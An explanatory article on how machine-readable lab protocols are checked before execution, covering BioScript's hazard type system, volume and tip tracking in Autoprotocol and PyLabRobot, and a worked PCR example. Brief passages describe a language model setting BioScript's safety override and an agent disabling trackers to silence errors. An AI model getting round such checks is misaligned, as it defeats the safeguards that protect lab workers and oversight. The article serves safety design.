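# Static checking and simulation of machine-readable laboratory protocols before execution

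## How an encoded protocol is checked before a robot runs it

Laboratory automation is the use of machines to do the manual work of an experiment, such as measuring out liquids, moving plates between instruments, heating and shaking samples, and taking readings. In biology, much of it relies on liquid handlers, robots that use pipettes to move measured volumes of liquid between containers. A liquid handler follows an encoded protocol, which is an experimental procedure written as program code or structured data that a machine can carry out. Because the protocol is text, software can check it for mistakes before any hardware moves.

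Language models now also write encoded protocols. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice, so a protocol may reach the robot without anyone reading it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it unsafe to generate robot commands directly from prose unless the commands are checked against the equipment, inventory, units, physical constraints and safety rules. It is still an open question how far such checks can determine whether an AI-generated experiment may run.

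### From intention to movement

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling the mixture. "Set up a PCR for these 23 samples" may be enough instruction for a colleague, but it leaves nearly every quantity unspecified. King quotes a published yeast protocol, "incubate with shaking overnight at 30 °C", and asks whether the shaking should be at 20 or 400 revolutions per minute, and whether overnight means 12 or 24 hours. The yeast may grow differently in each case. Filling such gaps requires decisions about the experiment rather than about language, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, so the ability to generate fluent code is not enough.

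Those decisions go into the encoded protocol. For the robots of Opentrons, which makes relatively low-cost liquid handlers, this is a Python file. It contains some descriptive data, the type of robot, the commands, and the positions of the labware (plates, tubes, tip racks and reservoirs) on the deck, the robot's work surface. A single line in the PCR file might specify a transfer of 45 µL from a tube to well A1 of a plate. That line expands into device commands to pick up a tip, move to the tube, descend to a certain height, draw 45 µL, rise, move to the plate, descend, and push the liquid out. The robot's motors carry out these commands, and the liquid normally ends up in the intended well.

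King compares the whole path to a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. A scientific intention becomes an experimental design, then a formal protocol, then a schedule that assigns actions to equipment, then device commands, and finally a monitored run that leaves a record. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pipeline. The software first checks the written protocol for defects and repairs them, then turns the text into a graph of operations, and then uses fixed rules to rewrite that graph in a vocabulary of 26 standard actions. "Add 100 µL of blue dye to every occupied well" is one operation in the first graph and 17 transfers in the second. The software then assigns work to particular devices and leaves a person to do anything the devices can't.

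The process has so many stages because a mistake can enter at any of them, and separating them makes it easier to find where. A correct design can be translated into the wrong commands for a given instrument. Li and colleagues note that if the written protocol is wrong, even a perfect translation produces valid code for an invalid experiment.

### Three points for a check

A static check examines a protocol's text or structure without running it. Commercial software does this routinely. The *VWorks Software User Guide*, for Agilent's automation software, lists the conditions that produce an error when the software compiles a protocol. These include a parameter outside its permitted range, a task that calls for labware missing from the system, and a pipetting step that dispenses more than the pipette has drawn up. Software can find all of these by comparing the protocol file with a list of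 equipment.

Simulation means running the protocol on a software model of the instruments. Agilent's *Simulating the protocol run* describes it as a virtual run, done after the compiler check, that performs the tasks without moving robots or labware. Simulation reveals problems of order and timing that are hard to see in the protocol's text, such as a deadlock, in which two plates each wait for the place the other occupies. It can also show that plates which should be treated identically spend different times at a critical step. Models range from little more than a timetable to a digital twin, a software replica of a particular laboratory that includes the shape and position of its equipment. *PRISM* (2026) uses a digital twin to rehearse the work of several robots together.

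A command check acts on each command just before the software sends it to a device. By then the devices can report their actual state, so the check can test preconditions, which are statements about the laboratory that must be true before an action is allowed. Liquid handlers from the Swiss manufacturer Tecan have a similar check. Tecan describes an error that occurs when the robot detects the liquid surface, calculates the available volume, and finds less than requested. The tip has already entered the well at that point, so this is partly a measurement made during the run. Checking commands this late can waste reagents, because the robot has already carried out 59 commands when the software refuses command 60.

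Products differ in how they handle a failed check. In Opentrons' graphical protocol editor, a protocol with a warning can still run, even when the planned volume would overflow a well, whereas an error makes the run fail. Agilent lets users with administrator privileges run a protocol despite its errors. A check is a safeguard only if the hardware rejects protocols that fail it, and many existing checks are closer to advice.

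A protocol that passes one check can still fail another. For example, a command with correct syntax can violate a physical precondition. Xu and colleagues therefore treat preconditions and runtime interlocks (mechanisms that block an unsafe action during the run) as separate checks, and do not count successful parsing as evidence of safety.

### The declarations behind a verdict

Every one of these checks compares the protocol with a description of the laboratory, and somebody has to supply that description.

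Labware dimensions come from definition files. Opentrons' *Labware* lists the wells of one common 96-well plate as 10.67 mm deep and 6.86 mm in diameter, and software can calculate volumes and positions from these dimensions. If a different plate is on the deck, every height calculated from the file may be wrong even though the check passes.

A protocol for an Opentrons robot can state how much liquid each well holds at the start, but Opentrons calls this figure "just a label". A user can label a 40 µL well as holding 50 µL of green water, then add blue water to the same well, and the labeling function will accept both. The documentation makes the user responsible for the labels' accuracy.

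Some instrument limits, the bounds on what a device can do or safely do, change with the device's settings. According to Opentrons' *Volume Modes*, certain 50 µL pipettes handle 5 to 50 µL in their ordinary mode and 1 to 30 µL in a low-volume mode. Whether such a pipette can draw 40 µL therefore depends on a setting made earlier in the protocol, so a check must account for the pipette's current mode as well as its model.

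A static check has to work out device states, such as a temperature or which plate is in which instrument, from the declared starting state and the commands so far, whereas a command check can query the device. Chemical identity is harder to check because a pipetting robot represents a tube's contents as a name in a file. Type systems that reject dangerous mixtures, such as BioScript's, depend entirely on those names being right.

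The result of a check therefore depends on whether its assumptions are true. King makes this point about scientific simulation in general. The output follows from the model, its parameters and its starting conditions, and if any of those is false, the simulation can be internally valid and still wrong about the world. For a liquid handler, the assumption most at risk is often that the deck is set up correctly, because a person does this by hand. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) lists the setup errors that occur: a plate in the wrong slot, the wrong tip rack, or a missing reservoir. On the robot studied, the Opentrons Flex, the only safeguard was the user's confirmation that the setup was correct.

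To catch setup mistakes, Qiu and colleagues place a webcam beside the robot and use software to compare its picture with the layout the protocol expects. During preparation for a respiratory virus test, 331 of 348 labware classifications (95.1%) agreed with the protocol, and 15 of the 17 errors came from confusing two similar aluminum blocks. This is useful evidence about plates and racks, but it comes from one laboratory and a correctly prepared deck, so it does not measure how many real setup mistakes the camera would catch. Qiu and colleagues also state that the system does not measure liquid volumes or detect a single missing tip, and it cannot stop a run.

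True declarations do not guarantee the outcome either. A robot commanded to dispense 100 µL may dispense a different amount because of calibration drift or a blockage. With thick liquids the error is systematic. Xu and colleagues report that air-displacement pipettes, which move liquid by moving a cushion of air, lose accuracy and precision above a viscosity of 100 centipoise, about a hundred times that of water. They therefore distinguish between the commanded condition, the actual condition and the condition an instrument observed, of which only the first is available to a check before the run.

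### Soundness, false alarms and branches

A check is sound if it rejects every protocol that has a fault covered by its model. A sound check for overflowing wells can therefore approve a protocol that would start a fire.

A type system is the clearest way to achieve soundness. It is a set of rules that assigns each value in a program a category and rejects programs that combine categories wrongly. In ordinary programming, this stops someone from dividing a number by a word. In a laboratory language, it could reject an instruction to heat a sample to 45 µL, because heating requires a temperature and 45 µL is a volume. The software checks only the categories, so it can find the error without executing anything.

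Ott, Loveless and colleagues (2021), in *BioScript*, proved soundness for their laboratory language in the standard way, with two lemmas. Their mathematical model of execution has no rule for carrying out an unsafe operation, so a program that reaches one gets stuck. The first lemma, progress, is that a program that passes the type check either has finished or can take another step. The second, preservation, is that the remaining program would still pass the check after that step. Applying both lemmas at each step shows that a program that passes the check never gets stuck, however long it runs.

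For protocols written in a general-purpose language such as Python, no program can decide correctly in every case whether a given fault will occur. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. A sound check that always returns an answer must therefore raise some false alarms, rejecting correct protocols because it cannot establish that they are safe. Ott and colleagues acknowledge this. Their software overestimates which chemicals each mixture might produce, rejects a program as a potential hazard when it can find no consistent assignment of types, and lets the user override the verdict. A check that rejects every protocol is also sound, so a claim of soundness means little without a count of false alarms. A laboratory that sees many false alarms will probably get used to overriding them.

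Branches that depend on measured data make these checks harder. One of the programs from Ott and colleagues runs a PCR in a droplet on a small chip. It repeats a heating cycle 50 times and measures the droplet in each cycle. If evaporation has reduced the droplet to 50 µL or less, the program adds a fresh one made from 25 µL of reagent mix and 25 µL of DNA solution. Replenishment can therefore use anywhere from 0 to 50 × 25 = 1,250 µL of reagent mix, depending on evaporation during the run. A sound static check of the supply has to assume 1,250 µL, so it will reject a reservoir holding 300 µL even if the real run would top up the droplet only four times.

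Simulation has the opposite weakness, because each simulated run follows only one path through the protocol. According to Opentrons' *Absorbance Plate Reader*, the documentation for a module that measures how much light each well absorbs, every reading in a simulation is zero. If a protocol adds reagent only when a reading exceeds 0.5, the simulation never reaches that instruction and misses any fault in it. Users can substitute dummy values, as the documentation recommends when a zero would cause a division error, but each set of values still tests only one path, and a protocol with ten independent yes-or-no branches has 1,024 paths.

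A command check can use the real reading, but it happens late. Amin (2021) describes Puddle, a platform that goes further by relying on feedback during the run instead of static checks. This suits experiments whose course nobody can predict, though it gives no assurance in advance that they can finish.

### A PCR preparation with five faults

The PCR from the start of the path is small enough to check by hand. A liquid handler puts 45 µL of master mix, a ready-made solution of the enzyme and other PCR ingredients, into each of 24 wells. The mix comes from one tube, which the file lists as holding 1,000 µL. The handler then adds 5 µL of template, the DNA to be copied, to 23 of the wells, using a different sample for each. The last well gets 5 µL of water instead and serves as the no-template control, so any copied DNA in it points to contamination. Each well ends up with 50 µL, and the plate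 goes to a thermocycler, which heats and cools it.

The preparation contains five faults.

1. The master mix runs short. Twenty-four wells at 45 µL need 1,080 µL, which is 80 µL more than the file lists.
2. The protocol draws the 5 µL volumes with a pipette whose working range is 20 to 300 µL.
3. The protocol sends the plate to the thermocycler while the thermocycler's lid is shut.
4. A tip that has touched template then touches the control. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, use this mistake as an example of an error in the experiment's logic, as opposed to a physical failure such as an air bubble in the tip.
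5. One tube does not hold what the file lists. Perhaps somebody swapped two tubes while loading the deck, or filled one from the wrong bottle.

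## BioScript: a type system that rejects dangerous mixtures

BioScript is a programming language for experiments on chips that move droplets, and it has the most complete type system so far for laboratory work. Ott and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, published it in 2018 and condensed the paper in 2021. The type checker rejects any program that uses a droplet that has already gone into something else, or that mixes chemicals US government agencies list as incompatible.

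The chip is a flat grid of electrodes. Software moves a droplet by switching on the electrode next to it and then switching off the one underneath. It can merge, split, or store droplets in the same way. Liquids come in from reservoirs around the edge, so there are no pipettes or tips. The programs read a little like recipes. A line such as `mixture = mix water with blood for 10s` needs no further detail, because the compiler works out which electrodes to switch.

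### One use per droplet

BioScript treats the instruction `y = x` as a transfer that leaves `x` empty. In most programming languages the same instruction copies a value, and afterwards both names refer to it, but giving a droplet a new name does not copy it. Ott and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a three-instruction program in which `mat` stands for any material. The checker goes through the program in order and keeps a set, X, of the variables that currently hold a material.

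| Instruction | X before | X after |
|---|---|---|
| `x = mat` | empty | {x} |
| `y = x` | {x} | {y} |
| `z = x` | {y} | rejected, because x is not in X |

A scientist who wants two droplets has to write a split instruction, which removes `x` from X and adds the names of the parts. Mixing removes both ingredients from X and adds the product.

After a branch, X keeps only the variables that both alternatives leave available. A loop passes only if every variable available at the start of an iteration is also available at the end, since the next iteration may need it. The PCR program that tops up an evaporating droplet meets this condition because its instruction `PCRMix = mix PCRMix with replacement` uses up the old droplet and gives the new one the same name.

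The rule for branches can cause a false alarm. Suppose a program mixes a sample with dye if a stored reading is high, and later saves the same sample if that reading is low. No run would use the sample twice, but the checker rejects the program because the sample is no longer in X after the first branch.

The single-use rule applies to droplets, not to the stock they come from. The PCR program refers to its master mix once before the loop and again inside it, and the compiler treats each reference as an instruction to dispense more. The type check doesn't account for how much is left in the reservoir, so detecting a shortage requires volume tracking.

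*Experimental Biological Protocols with Formal Semantics* (2017) presents an earlier language that is stricter on this point, requiring a program to use each named sample exactly once. Discarding a sample counts as a use, so forgetting one is also an error. BioScript, by contrast, accepts a droplet that the program never uses again.

### Reactivity groups as types

BioScript takes its chemistry from a public classification by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The agencies sorted about 9,800 chemicals into 68 reactivity groups, whose members have similar properties. The classification rates combinations of chemicals as compatible, caution or incompatible.

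BioScript uses each of the 68 groups as a type. Many chemicals belong to several groups, so a variable carries a union type, which is a set of groups. For example, nitric acid is in group 2, and tetrachloroethylene is in groups 17 and 28. The materials in Ott and colleagues' test programs belonged to three groups on average.

When a program contains the instruction `x := mix x1 with x2 for t`, the checker applies this rule:

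```
x1 : ∪Mat_i        x2 : ∪Mat_j        t : R
interact-abs(Mat_i, Mat_j) ⊆ Γ(x)   for each i and j
------------------------------------------------------
accept, and replace X with (X \ {x1, x2}) ∪ {x}
```

Every condition above the line must hold before the checker does what is below it. The top row requires x1 and x2 to be available materials, each with its set of groups, and the mixing time t to be a real number. Γ (gamma) lists every variable's type, so Γ(x) is the type of the product. The function interact-abs takes one group from each ingredient, looks up the pair in a precomputed table, and returns the groups that the mixture may contain. The type of x must include all of them. The table has no valid entry for a hazardous pair, so the condition fails and the checker rejects the program.

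Checking a mixture of nitric acid and tetrachloroethylene takes two lookups, for the group pairs (2, 17) and (2, 28). At least one pair is hazardous, so the type system rejects the mixture. The rule also works for loops. In the PCR program, the type of `PCRMix` must include every group that a fresh droplet could add, so a single check covers all 50 cycles.

Ott and colleagues computed the table in 31 minutes, and every program can use it. To fill the entry for two groups, their software checks every pair of chemicals with one from each group. If any pair is incompatible, the software marks the whole entry as hazardous. Otherwise, a commercial chemistry library identifies the groups that any newly formed chemicals belong to, and the software adds those groups to the entry. It also adds the two original groups, because reactions leave some of their ingredients behind. For example, mixing an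 acid with a base gives salt water that still contains a little of both.

Filling the table this way makes BioScript overestimate the contents of a mixture. With 9,800 chemicals in 68 groups, a group has at least 144 members on average, and an average entry covers more than 20,000 pairs. BioScript can reject a mixture of two harmless chemicals because two other chemicals from the same groups would be dangerous together.

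Since the original groups always stay in the result, types also grow as a protocol goes on. If each ingredient has three groups and none overlap, the first mixture needs nine lookups, adding a third ingredient needs at least 18, and adding a fourth at least 27. Any one of those lookups can reject the program, so a long protocol has more chances to raise a false alarm than a short one, even if it dilutes the early ingredients to almost nothing.

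The compiler works out these sets so that users don't have to write them. It collects the conditions from all the instructions and passes them to Z3, a general-purpose solver, which searches for a set of groups for each variable that satisfies every condition. Ott and colleagues proved that this search succeeds whenever a valid assignment exists. When it fails, the software can't identify the instruction responsible, so a scientist, or a language model trying to repair its own protocol, is told only that there is a potential hazard somewhere. Ott and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

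### The premises of the proof

In BioScript's model of execution, a mix instruction gets stuck if one of its variables is empty or if the two actual materials react dangerously. The proof by progress and preservation therefore rules out both double use and hazardous mixing, on every branch and for any number of loop iterations.

The proof assumes that the table is conservative, meaning that if two real chemicals are unsafe together, the entry for their groups is hazardous. The software fills the table in a way that ensures this for chemicals that EPA and NOAA have classified, but the proof assumes that the agencies' judgments are correct.

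The lemmas also require what Ott and colleagues call consistency, meaning that each available variable holds a material that belongs to its type. This is written σ(x) ∈ Γ(x), where σ records the actual contents. Every step of an accepted program preserves consistency, but the run has to start with it. If somebody fills the water reservoir with nitric acid, σ(water) is not in Γ(water), and the proof doesn't cover anything that follows.

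The model does not cover some dangers. The core language in the 2018 paper has instructions for assigning, mixing, splitting, branching and looping, but none for heating. The type system also checks only the mixtures that the programmer wrote down. Two droplets that collide while crossing the chip will also mix, and a droplet can pick up residue that an earlier one left on the surface. The compiler stages that place and route the droplets are responsible for preventing this.

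### Five accidents and a few safe assays

To evaluate BioScript, Ott and colleagues wrote versions of five documented accidents in it, and the checker rejected all five. Three of the accidents came from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, including one in which nitric acid mixed with methanol. Another involved two swimming-pool chemicals. In the fifth, a student caused an explosion by combining acetone with a mixture of sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide.

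It also accepted every assay in a set known to be safe, including PCR and a glucose test. Both versions of the paper give the size of this set as 14, but the 2018 version lists results for 13 safe assays and the condensed version for 12. The correct count is probably 13, because the reported average time for solving the type constraints, 1.594 seconds, equals the mean for the 18 programs listed in the 2018 version (five accidents and 13 safe assays).

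Amin expects scientists to adapt encoded protocols to new purposes, and points out that somebody should then make sure the guarantees still hold. BioScript can recheck each variant in a second or two of computing, which would also be fast enough for a self-driving laboratory that generates hundreds of variants.

Eighteen short programs are enough to show that the check works as designed, but they are weak evidence about false alarms, since there are few safe assays and the researchers chose them. One of the paper's examples looks like a false alarm. Ott and colleagues compare two published routes to acetaminophen, a common painkiller, and BioScript rejects one for mixing water with acetonitrile, which the paper says creates hydrogen cyanide. But chemists routinely mix those two liquids as a solvent for liquid chromatography, and at room temperature the mixture does not give off hydrogen cyanide.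 The swimming-pool mixture is dangerous, so the verdict on it was right, but the label "mustard gas" is wrong because neither chemical contains the sulfur that mustard gas requires.

### Temperature, concentration and volume

BioScript's types record only reactivity groups. Ott and colleagues list temperature, pH, volume and concentration as properties to add. Because the types don't include temperature, the check gives the same result whether a program heats a flammable solvent to 40 °C or 400 °C.

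*ChemStor*, by Ott, Tan and colleagues, describes a 1997 fire at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, that shows how much such details can matter. A chemistry class had combined three dissolved chemicals without incident. During the cleanup, spilled powder of the same three chemicals went into a waste container, which ended up under a leaking sink. Drops of water set off a violent reaction, and the fire badly damaged the laboratory. The chemicals have the same reactivity groups as powders and in solution, so BioScript would either reject the harmless class experiment or accept the mixture that caused the fire, depending on whether its table forbids combining these chemicals with water.

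Adding the missing properties to the types is possible in principle. Ott and colleagues suggest dividing concentration and volume into ranges such as low, medium and high, so that the table stays finite. With three ranges for each property, a droplet could have 68 × 3 × 3 = 612 descriptions, and the table would grow from 2,346 distinct pairs of groups to 187,578 pairs of descriptions. The lack of data is a bigger obstacle than the table's size, because the available chemical databases don't report which of those combinations are dangerous.

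In the 2017 language, by contrast, samples have concentrations, a volume and a temperature, and the semantics describe how these change over time. A successor, *A Language for Modeling And Optimizing Experimental Biological Protocols* (2021), adds random variation in the reactions and in the handling steps, and can verify requirements for a protocol's correct execution. But the 2017 language needs a fixed list of reactions, so it can't warn of a reaction that nobody put on the list. BioScript doesn't need such a list, though its table doesn't show how much of any substance will form.

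Later work from the Riverside group has mostly applied the reactivity groups in new settings. A thesis, *Programming Safe Chemistry on Laboratories-on-a-Chip*, extends the language and its type system to chips in which liquid flows continuously. ChemStor applies the groups to storage and waste disposal. It builds a graph that links every pair of incompatible chemicals, then finds the smallest number of containers that keeps linked chemicals apart. It also tracks volumes. Ott and colleagues report that, for each of ten real accidents, ChemStor found an arrangement that would have prevented it.

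ChemStor also handles doubtful cases more conservatively than BioScript. It either refers a "caution" pair to an expert or treats it as incompatible, and it marks any chemical missing from the EPA/NOAA list as unknown, which calls for expert review. BioScript's table marks only incompatible pairs as hazardous, so a "caution" pair passes.

### Labels and feedback

The PCR preparation with five faults would pass a check of this kind because its ingredients are chemically compatible and none of the faults causes a dangerous reaction. The swapped tube matters most here because it breaks the consistency premise.

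BioScript gets its hazard classes from government agencies, but some newer software gets them from a language model. *LabBuilder* (2026), a system that generates three-dimensional laboratory layouts, uses Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to label each item with classes such as acid, base, oxidizer, active metal and flammable. Software then turns those labels into chemical safety constraints. This covers items that are on no official list, but if the model fails to label an oxidizer, any constraint that depends on that label will be missing, and the layout will pass.

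Puddle, a platform for the same kind of chip, addresses the separate problem of physical errors during the run. In *Puddle* (2019), Willsey, Stephenson and colleagues set out to make these chips less error-prone and easier to program. The University of Washington, where the project is based, describes a computer vision system that detects when a droplet has moved wrongly and automatically corrects the error. According to *Scaling Microfluidics to Complex, Dynamic Protocols* (2019), Puddle manages the liquids while the program runs, so programmers can freely combine droplet operations with ordinary computation. BioScript is more restricted and has neither arrays nor recursion.

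A camera can show that a droplet is stuck, which no type system can, but it is much less useful against chemical hazards because two clear droplets look harmless until they touch. A laboratory could reasonably want both kinds of protection, and BioScript's design allows both. Its execution engine uses sensor readings to recover from faults on the chip, and it can also look up each pair of chemicals again just before mixing them, which amounts to a command check.

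### Safe reactions and acceptable purposes

Chemists sometimes have good reason to make something dangerous. Chlorine, for example, is a deadly gas but also a raw material for PVC pipes. Ott and colleagues provide the override for such cases, which is sensible for a chemist who understands the reaction and has a fume hood. If a language model writes the protocol and can also set the override, the type check no longer stops it from specifying a dangerous mixture.

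BioScript's type check can also accept an experiment that nobody should run, because it rejects only dangerous mixtures. Several of the assays that it accepted are named after controlled drugs, including fentanyl, heroin and oxycodone. These appear to be tests for detecting the drugs, not recipes for making them, because the papers that Ott and colleagues cite for them describe immunoassays, which use antibodies to find a substance in a sample. But the type check would also accept a synthesis of a controlled drug, provided that it never combined chemicals from conflicting groups.

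In BioScript, a program counts as "safe" if it causes no hazardous reaction according to the table. The check does not cover the experiment's purpose or its biology. The PCR program gets the same result whatever DNA the template contains, because the template's type does not include the sequence. Screening for misuse therefore requires a separate check that uses information about sequences, products and users, which the table of reactivity groups does not contain.

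## Autoprotocol and PyLabRobot: counting liquid, tips and units

Volume tracking, which keeps a running total of the liquid that should be in each container, can find the shortage of master mix that BioScript's type check misses. Software can count pipette tips in a similar way. Two open-source Python libraries, Autoprotocol and PyLabRobot, are practical examples. Autoprotocol turns a Python program into a data file that a laboratory elsewhere can carry out. PyLabRobot, which Wierenga, Golas and colleagues describe in *PyLabRobot* (2023), controls liquid handlers from Hamilton, Tecan and Opentrons through one shared set of commands.

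### A running total for every container

The calculation needs each container's current volume, its capacity and its dead volume, which is liquid that the pipette cannot draw up. For a transfer of q microliters, the software does the following:

```
if volume[source] - q < dead_volume[source]:        reject (underflow)
if volume[destination] + q > capacity[destination]: reject (overflow)
volume[source]      = volume[source] - q
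volume[destination] = volume[destination] + q
```

A volume check has to follow the order of the transfers, because comparing only final totals can miss an overflow. For example, a 200 µL well can receive 150 µL, lose 100 µL to another plate, and receive another 150 µL without ever holding more than 200 µL. If the protocol made both additions first, the well would have to hold 300 µL, although the final total would still be 200 µL.

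The PCR preparation needs 1,080 µL of master mix, and the file lists 1,000 µL. The total runs down like this:

| Wells filled | Left in tube | Next 45 µL, no dead volume | Next 45 µL, 50 µL dead volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 µL | accepted, leaves 55 µL | accepted, leaves 55 µL |
| 21 | 55 µL | accepted, leaves 10 µL | rejected |
| 22 | 10 µL | rejected | not reached |

If the pipette could empty the tube completely, the check would fail at well 23. With 50 µL of dead volume, the robot can fill only 21 wells, and the tube would have to start with 1,130 µL for the robot to fill every well.

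Good error messages make this kind of fault easy to locate. The Python package robotools, which is used to plan liquid transfers, has separate errors for overflow and underflow. Each error gives the labware, the well, the current volume, the planned change and the threshold it would cross. Here the last three values would be 55 µL, 45 µL and 50 µL. These details are far more useful to a language model repairing its own protocol than BioScript's report of a potential hazard somewhere in the program.

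Even so, the error message describes only the first transfer that fails. That transfer would leave 10 µL in the tube where 50 µL must remain, so a model that fixes only that shortfall will add 40 µL. The next check then fails at well 23, and the one after that at well 24. The model needs three repairs to reach 1,130 µL unless it calculates the total volume needed itself.

Whoever describes the labware sets the thresholds. An example in robotools' *Large Volume Handling* declares a water trough with a minimum of 5,000 µL, a maximum of 100,000 µL and a starting volume of 20,000 µL, which leaves 15,000 µL for a protocol to use. If the user had left the minimum at zero, the same check would approve a protocol that draws air.

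Protocols that draw from the same container also need a combined total. Two protocols that each use 600 µL from a 1,000 µL tube will both pass when checked separately, but the tube cannot supply both. This matters for a self-driving laboratory, which may generate its next protocol while the last one is still running. *Virtualizing Existing Fluidic Programs* (Winston, Willsey and Ceze, 2022) describes software that runs several Opentrons protocols on one robot at the same time. The software intercepts each command to draw up liquid and splits its record of the fluid into the part now in the pipette and the part left behind. With one record for the whole robot, a check could compare the protocols' combined demand with the supply.

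### Units and containers in Autoprotocol

A volume in Autoprotocol is a string that includes its unit, such as `50:microliter`. Autoprotocol rejects a bare 50 as the volume of a well because it could mean microliters or milliliters. It also checks what kind of quantity the unit measures, so it rejects a time limit of 45 microliters.

A unit check does not show whether the amount is right. If a language model writes 45 milliliters instead of 45 microliters, the value passes because both are units of volume. The library can catch this mistake with a capacity check, which compares the volume a program declares for a well with the maximum for that container type and raises an error if the volume is too large. But the capacity check misses wrong volumes that still fit in the well, such as 45 nanoliters or 54 microliters in place of 45 microliters.

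In the binary arithmetic that most programs use, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, and an excess that small is enough to raise a false alarm about a container that is exactly full. Autoprotocol's developers switched to decimal numbers for all quantities in 2018, according to its *Changelog*.

Each container needs a type that the library recognizes and a name that no other container in the protocol has. The program must also specify whether to store the container at one of several temperatures or discard it after the run. This rule exists because the person who wrote the protocol may be far from the laboratory and unable to put the plate in the refrigerator.

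Some volume limits depend on the instrument as well as the container. A magnetic comb, which moves magnetic beads between wells, displaces liquid when it dips into a plate, so a well that holds a given volume without the comb may overflow with it. In February 2023 the developers set the maximum volume for two deep-well plates to 1.8 mL and added a check on the working volume with the comb in place. The same month, they fixed a fault in detecting invalid volumes for magnetic transfers.

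The changelog also shows that the code for a check can be wrong, and it records fixes for two faults that would have produced no error message. The developers added an instruction for evaporating liquid in August 2019, but until October 2021 the library did not subtract the evaporated liquid from the recorded volumes of the wells. Until October 2020, the library also ignored dead volume in one kind of acoustic transfer, which moves droplets with sound.

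According to Autoprotocol's *Container Helper Functions*, a function in a companion library can test a well against its dead volume or a more cautious safe minimum. The function returns a message describing the problem if the test fails and nothing if it passes, so the program continues after a failure unless its author included a line to check the result. An error that stops the program is safer, particularly when a language model writes the code and may leave that line out.

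The companion library can also subtract the dead volume from a well's recorded volume in advance, but a later check could then subtract it again. A 1,000 µL tube with 50 µL of dead volume has 950 µL available, enough for 21 wells. If a later check subtracts another 50 µL, it will allow only 20. The documentation describes a setting that prevents this, but the programmer has to remember to use it.

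### What the laboratory still has to check

The file that Autoprotocol exports lists the containers, the instructions, any time limits, and the wells' names and properties, but not the volumes that the Python program recorded. An existing plate appears as an identification number from the laboratory's inventory, so the laboratory has to look up how much liquid the plate holds and track the volumes again. This is probably the right arrangement, because the laboratory's own records are more likely to be up to date than a number that a remote user typed in or a language model made up.

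Scheduling is also left to the laboratory. The library checks each time limit on its own and will reject, for example, a maximum delay that is shorter than the minimum. But if a protocol requires two steps to happen within one minute of each other and puts a ten-minute centrifuge spin between them, no laboratory could carry it out, even though each instruction is valid. The documentation warns users that time limits can make a protocol impossible to schedule, and leaves them to avoid this.

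Autoprotocol files are easier to check than ordinary programs in one respect. Winston and colleagues class Autoprotocol as a system with static control flow, meaning that the steps do not depend on measurements made during the run. A single pass through the instructions therefore covers every possible run. But the PCR program that tops up an evaporating droplet can be written as a fixed list only if the number of top-ups is decided beforehand.

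### PyLabRobot's tree and trackers

PyLabRobot protocols are Python programs, so they can branch on a measurement. The library represents the deck as a tree, with the deck at the root, carriers on the deck, plates on the carriers, and wells in the plates. It stores each object's position relative to the object that holds it. If a carrier is 100 mm from the edge of the deck, a plate is 5 mm from the edge of the carrier, and a well is 14 mm from the edge of the plate, the well is 100 + 5 + 14 = 119 mm from the edge of the deck.

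When somebody moves the carrier, only one number has to change, but an error in that number shifts the calculated position of every well on the carrier. The columns of a standard 96-well plate are 9 mm apart, so a 9 mm error in the carrier's position would send the pipette to the neighboring column every time. The tree would still be consistent and the volumes would add up correctly, but they would be recorded for the wrong wells.

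The library does catch some layout mistakes. It raises an error if a program puts a plate or tip rack in a carrier spot that already holds one, and it checks for duplicate names. A commercial toolkit for Hamilton robots has similar checks. In its simulator, which UniteLabs' *Your First Protocol* walks through, a program fails as soon as it places labware outside the deck or where it collides with other labware.

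PyLabRobot counts with objects called trackers. Before it sends a command, a volume tracker checks the command against the current volumes and any operations already queued. The queue matters because a liquid handler often uses several pipette channels at once. If eight channels are each told to draw 100 µL from a trough that holds 500 µL, any one of these operations would pass on its own. But the first five queued operations reserve all 500 µL, so the sixth fails before anything moves.

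If the robot completes all the queued operations, the software saves the new totals. If something goes wrong, it deletes the queue and restores the old totals. The old totals are correct if no liquid moved, but a robot can also fail partway. If three channels had already drawn up their 100 µL, the restored total would be 300 µL too high, and a program that retried would start from the wrong volume.

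Tip trackers record which positions in a rack hold tips and which channels carry one. K-Dense's *pylabrobot skill*, a guide for AI agents that was checked against PyLabRobot 0.2.1 in July 2026, names two tip errors, `NoTipError` and `HasTipError`. In UniteLabs' software, a tip moves from a rack to the pipette, then back to a rack or into the waste. The software tracks the volume of liquid in the tip as it would for any other container. UniteLabs' *Tip Handling* shows that requesting the next tip from an empty rack also produces an error.

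The PCR preparation needs 25 tips if one tip dispenses all the master mix and each of the 24 later additions gets a fresh one. A rack of 96 is enough for three runs and leaves 21 tips, so the fourth run fails. Software can predict this only if it tracks which tips have been used from one run to the next. Agilent offers this as an option for its Bravo liquid handler, and users who turn it off have to specify the tip positions themselves.

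Counting tips does not reveal the contaminated control. The protocol uses a tip that has touched template, but the tracker records only that the channel carries a tip, so the command passes. K-Dense supplies a stricter planning tool that rejects any policy other than a new tip for every transfer. It would catch the mistake, but it would also reject the harmless use of one tip to put master mix into 24 empty wells. Following its rule would raise the total from 25 tips to 48.

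The trackers also do not detect when a protocol uses the wrong pipette. They reject a transfer if the source has too little liquid or if the tip or destination would overflow. A 5 µL transfer passes these checks even with a pipette that works only from 20 to 300 µL, because none of them sets a minimum volume.

A protocol should not rely on the trackers being on by default. K-Dense's guide requires enabling both before any operation. One line of code turns each tracker on or off, but the guide forbids turning them off just to get rid of a tip error. That is a sensible rule for an AI agent told to make a failing program run. For a safety gate, it would be better to set the trackers outside the protocol, where the program cannot change them.

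### Running the protocol without a robot

PyLabRobot separates its bookkeeping code from the backend, the code that communicates with a particular robot. A user can therefore replace the robot's backend with a software-only one, which prints the planned operations and updates the totals. The same bookkeeping code checks commands when the robot's backend is in use and simulates the protocol when the software-only backend is in use.

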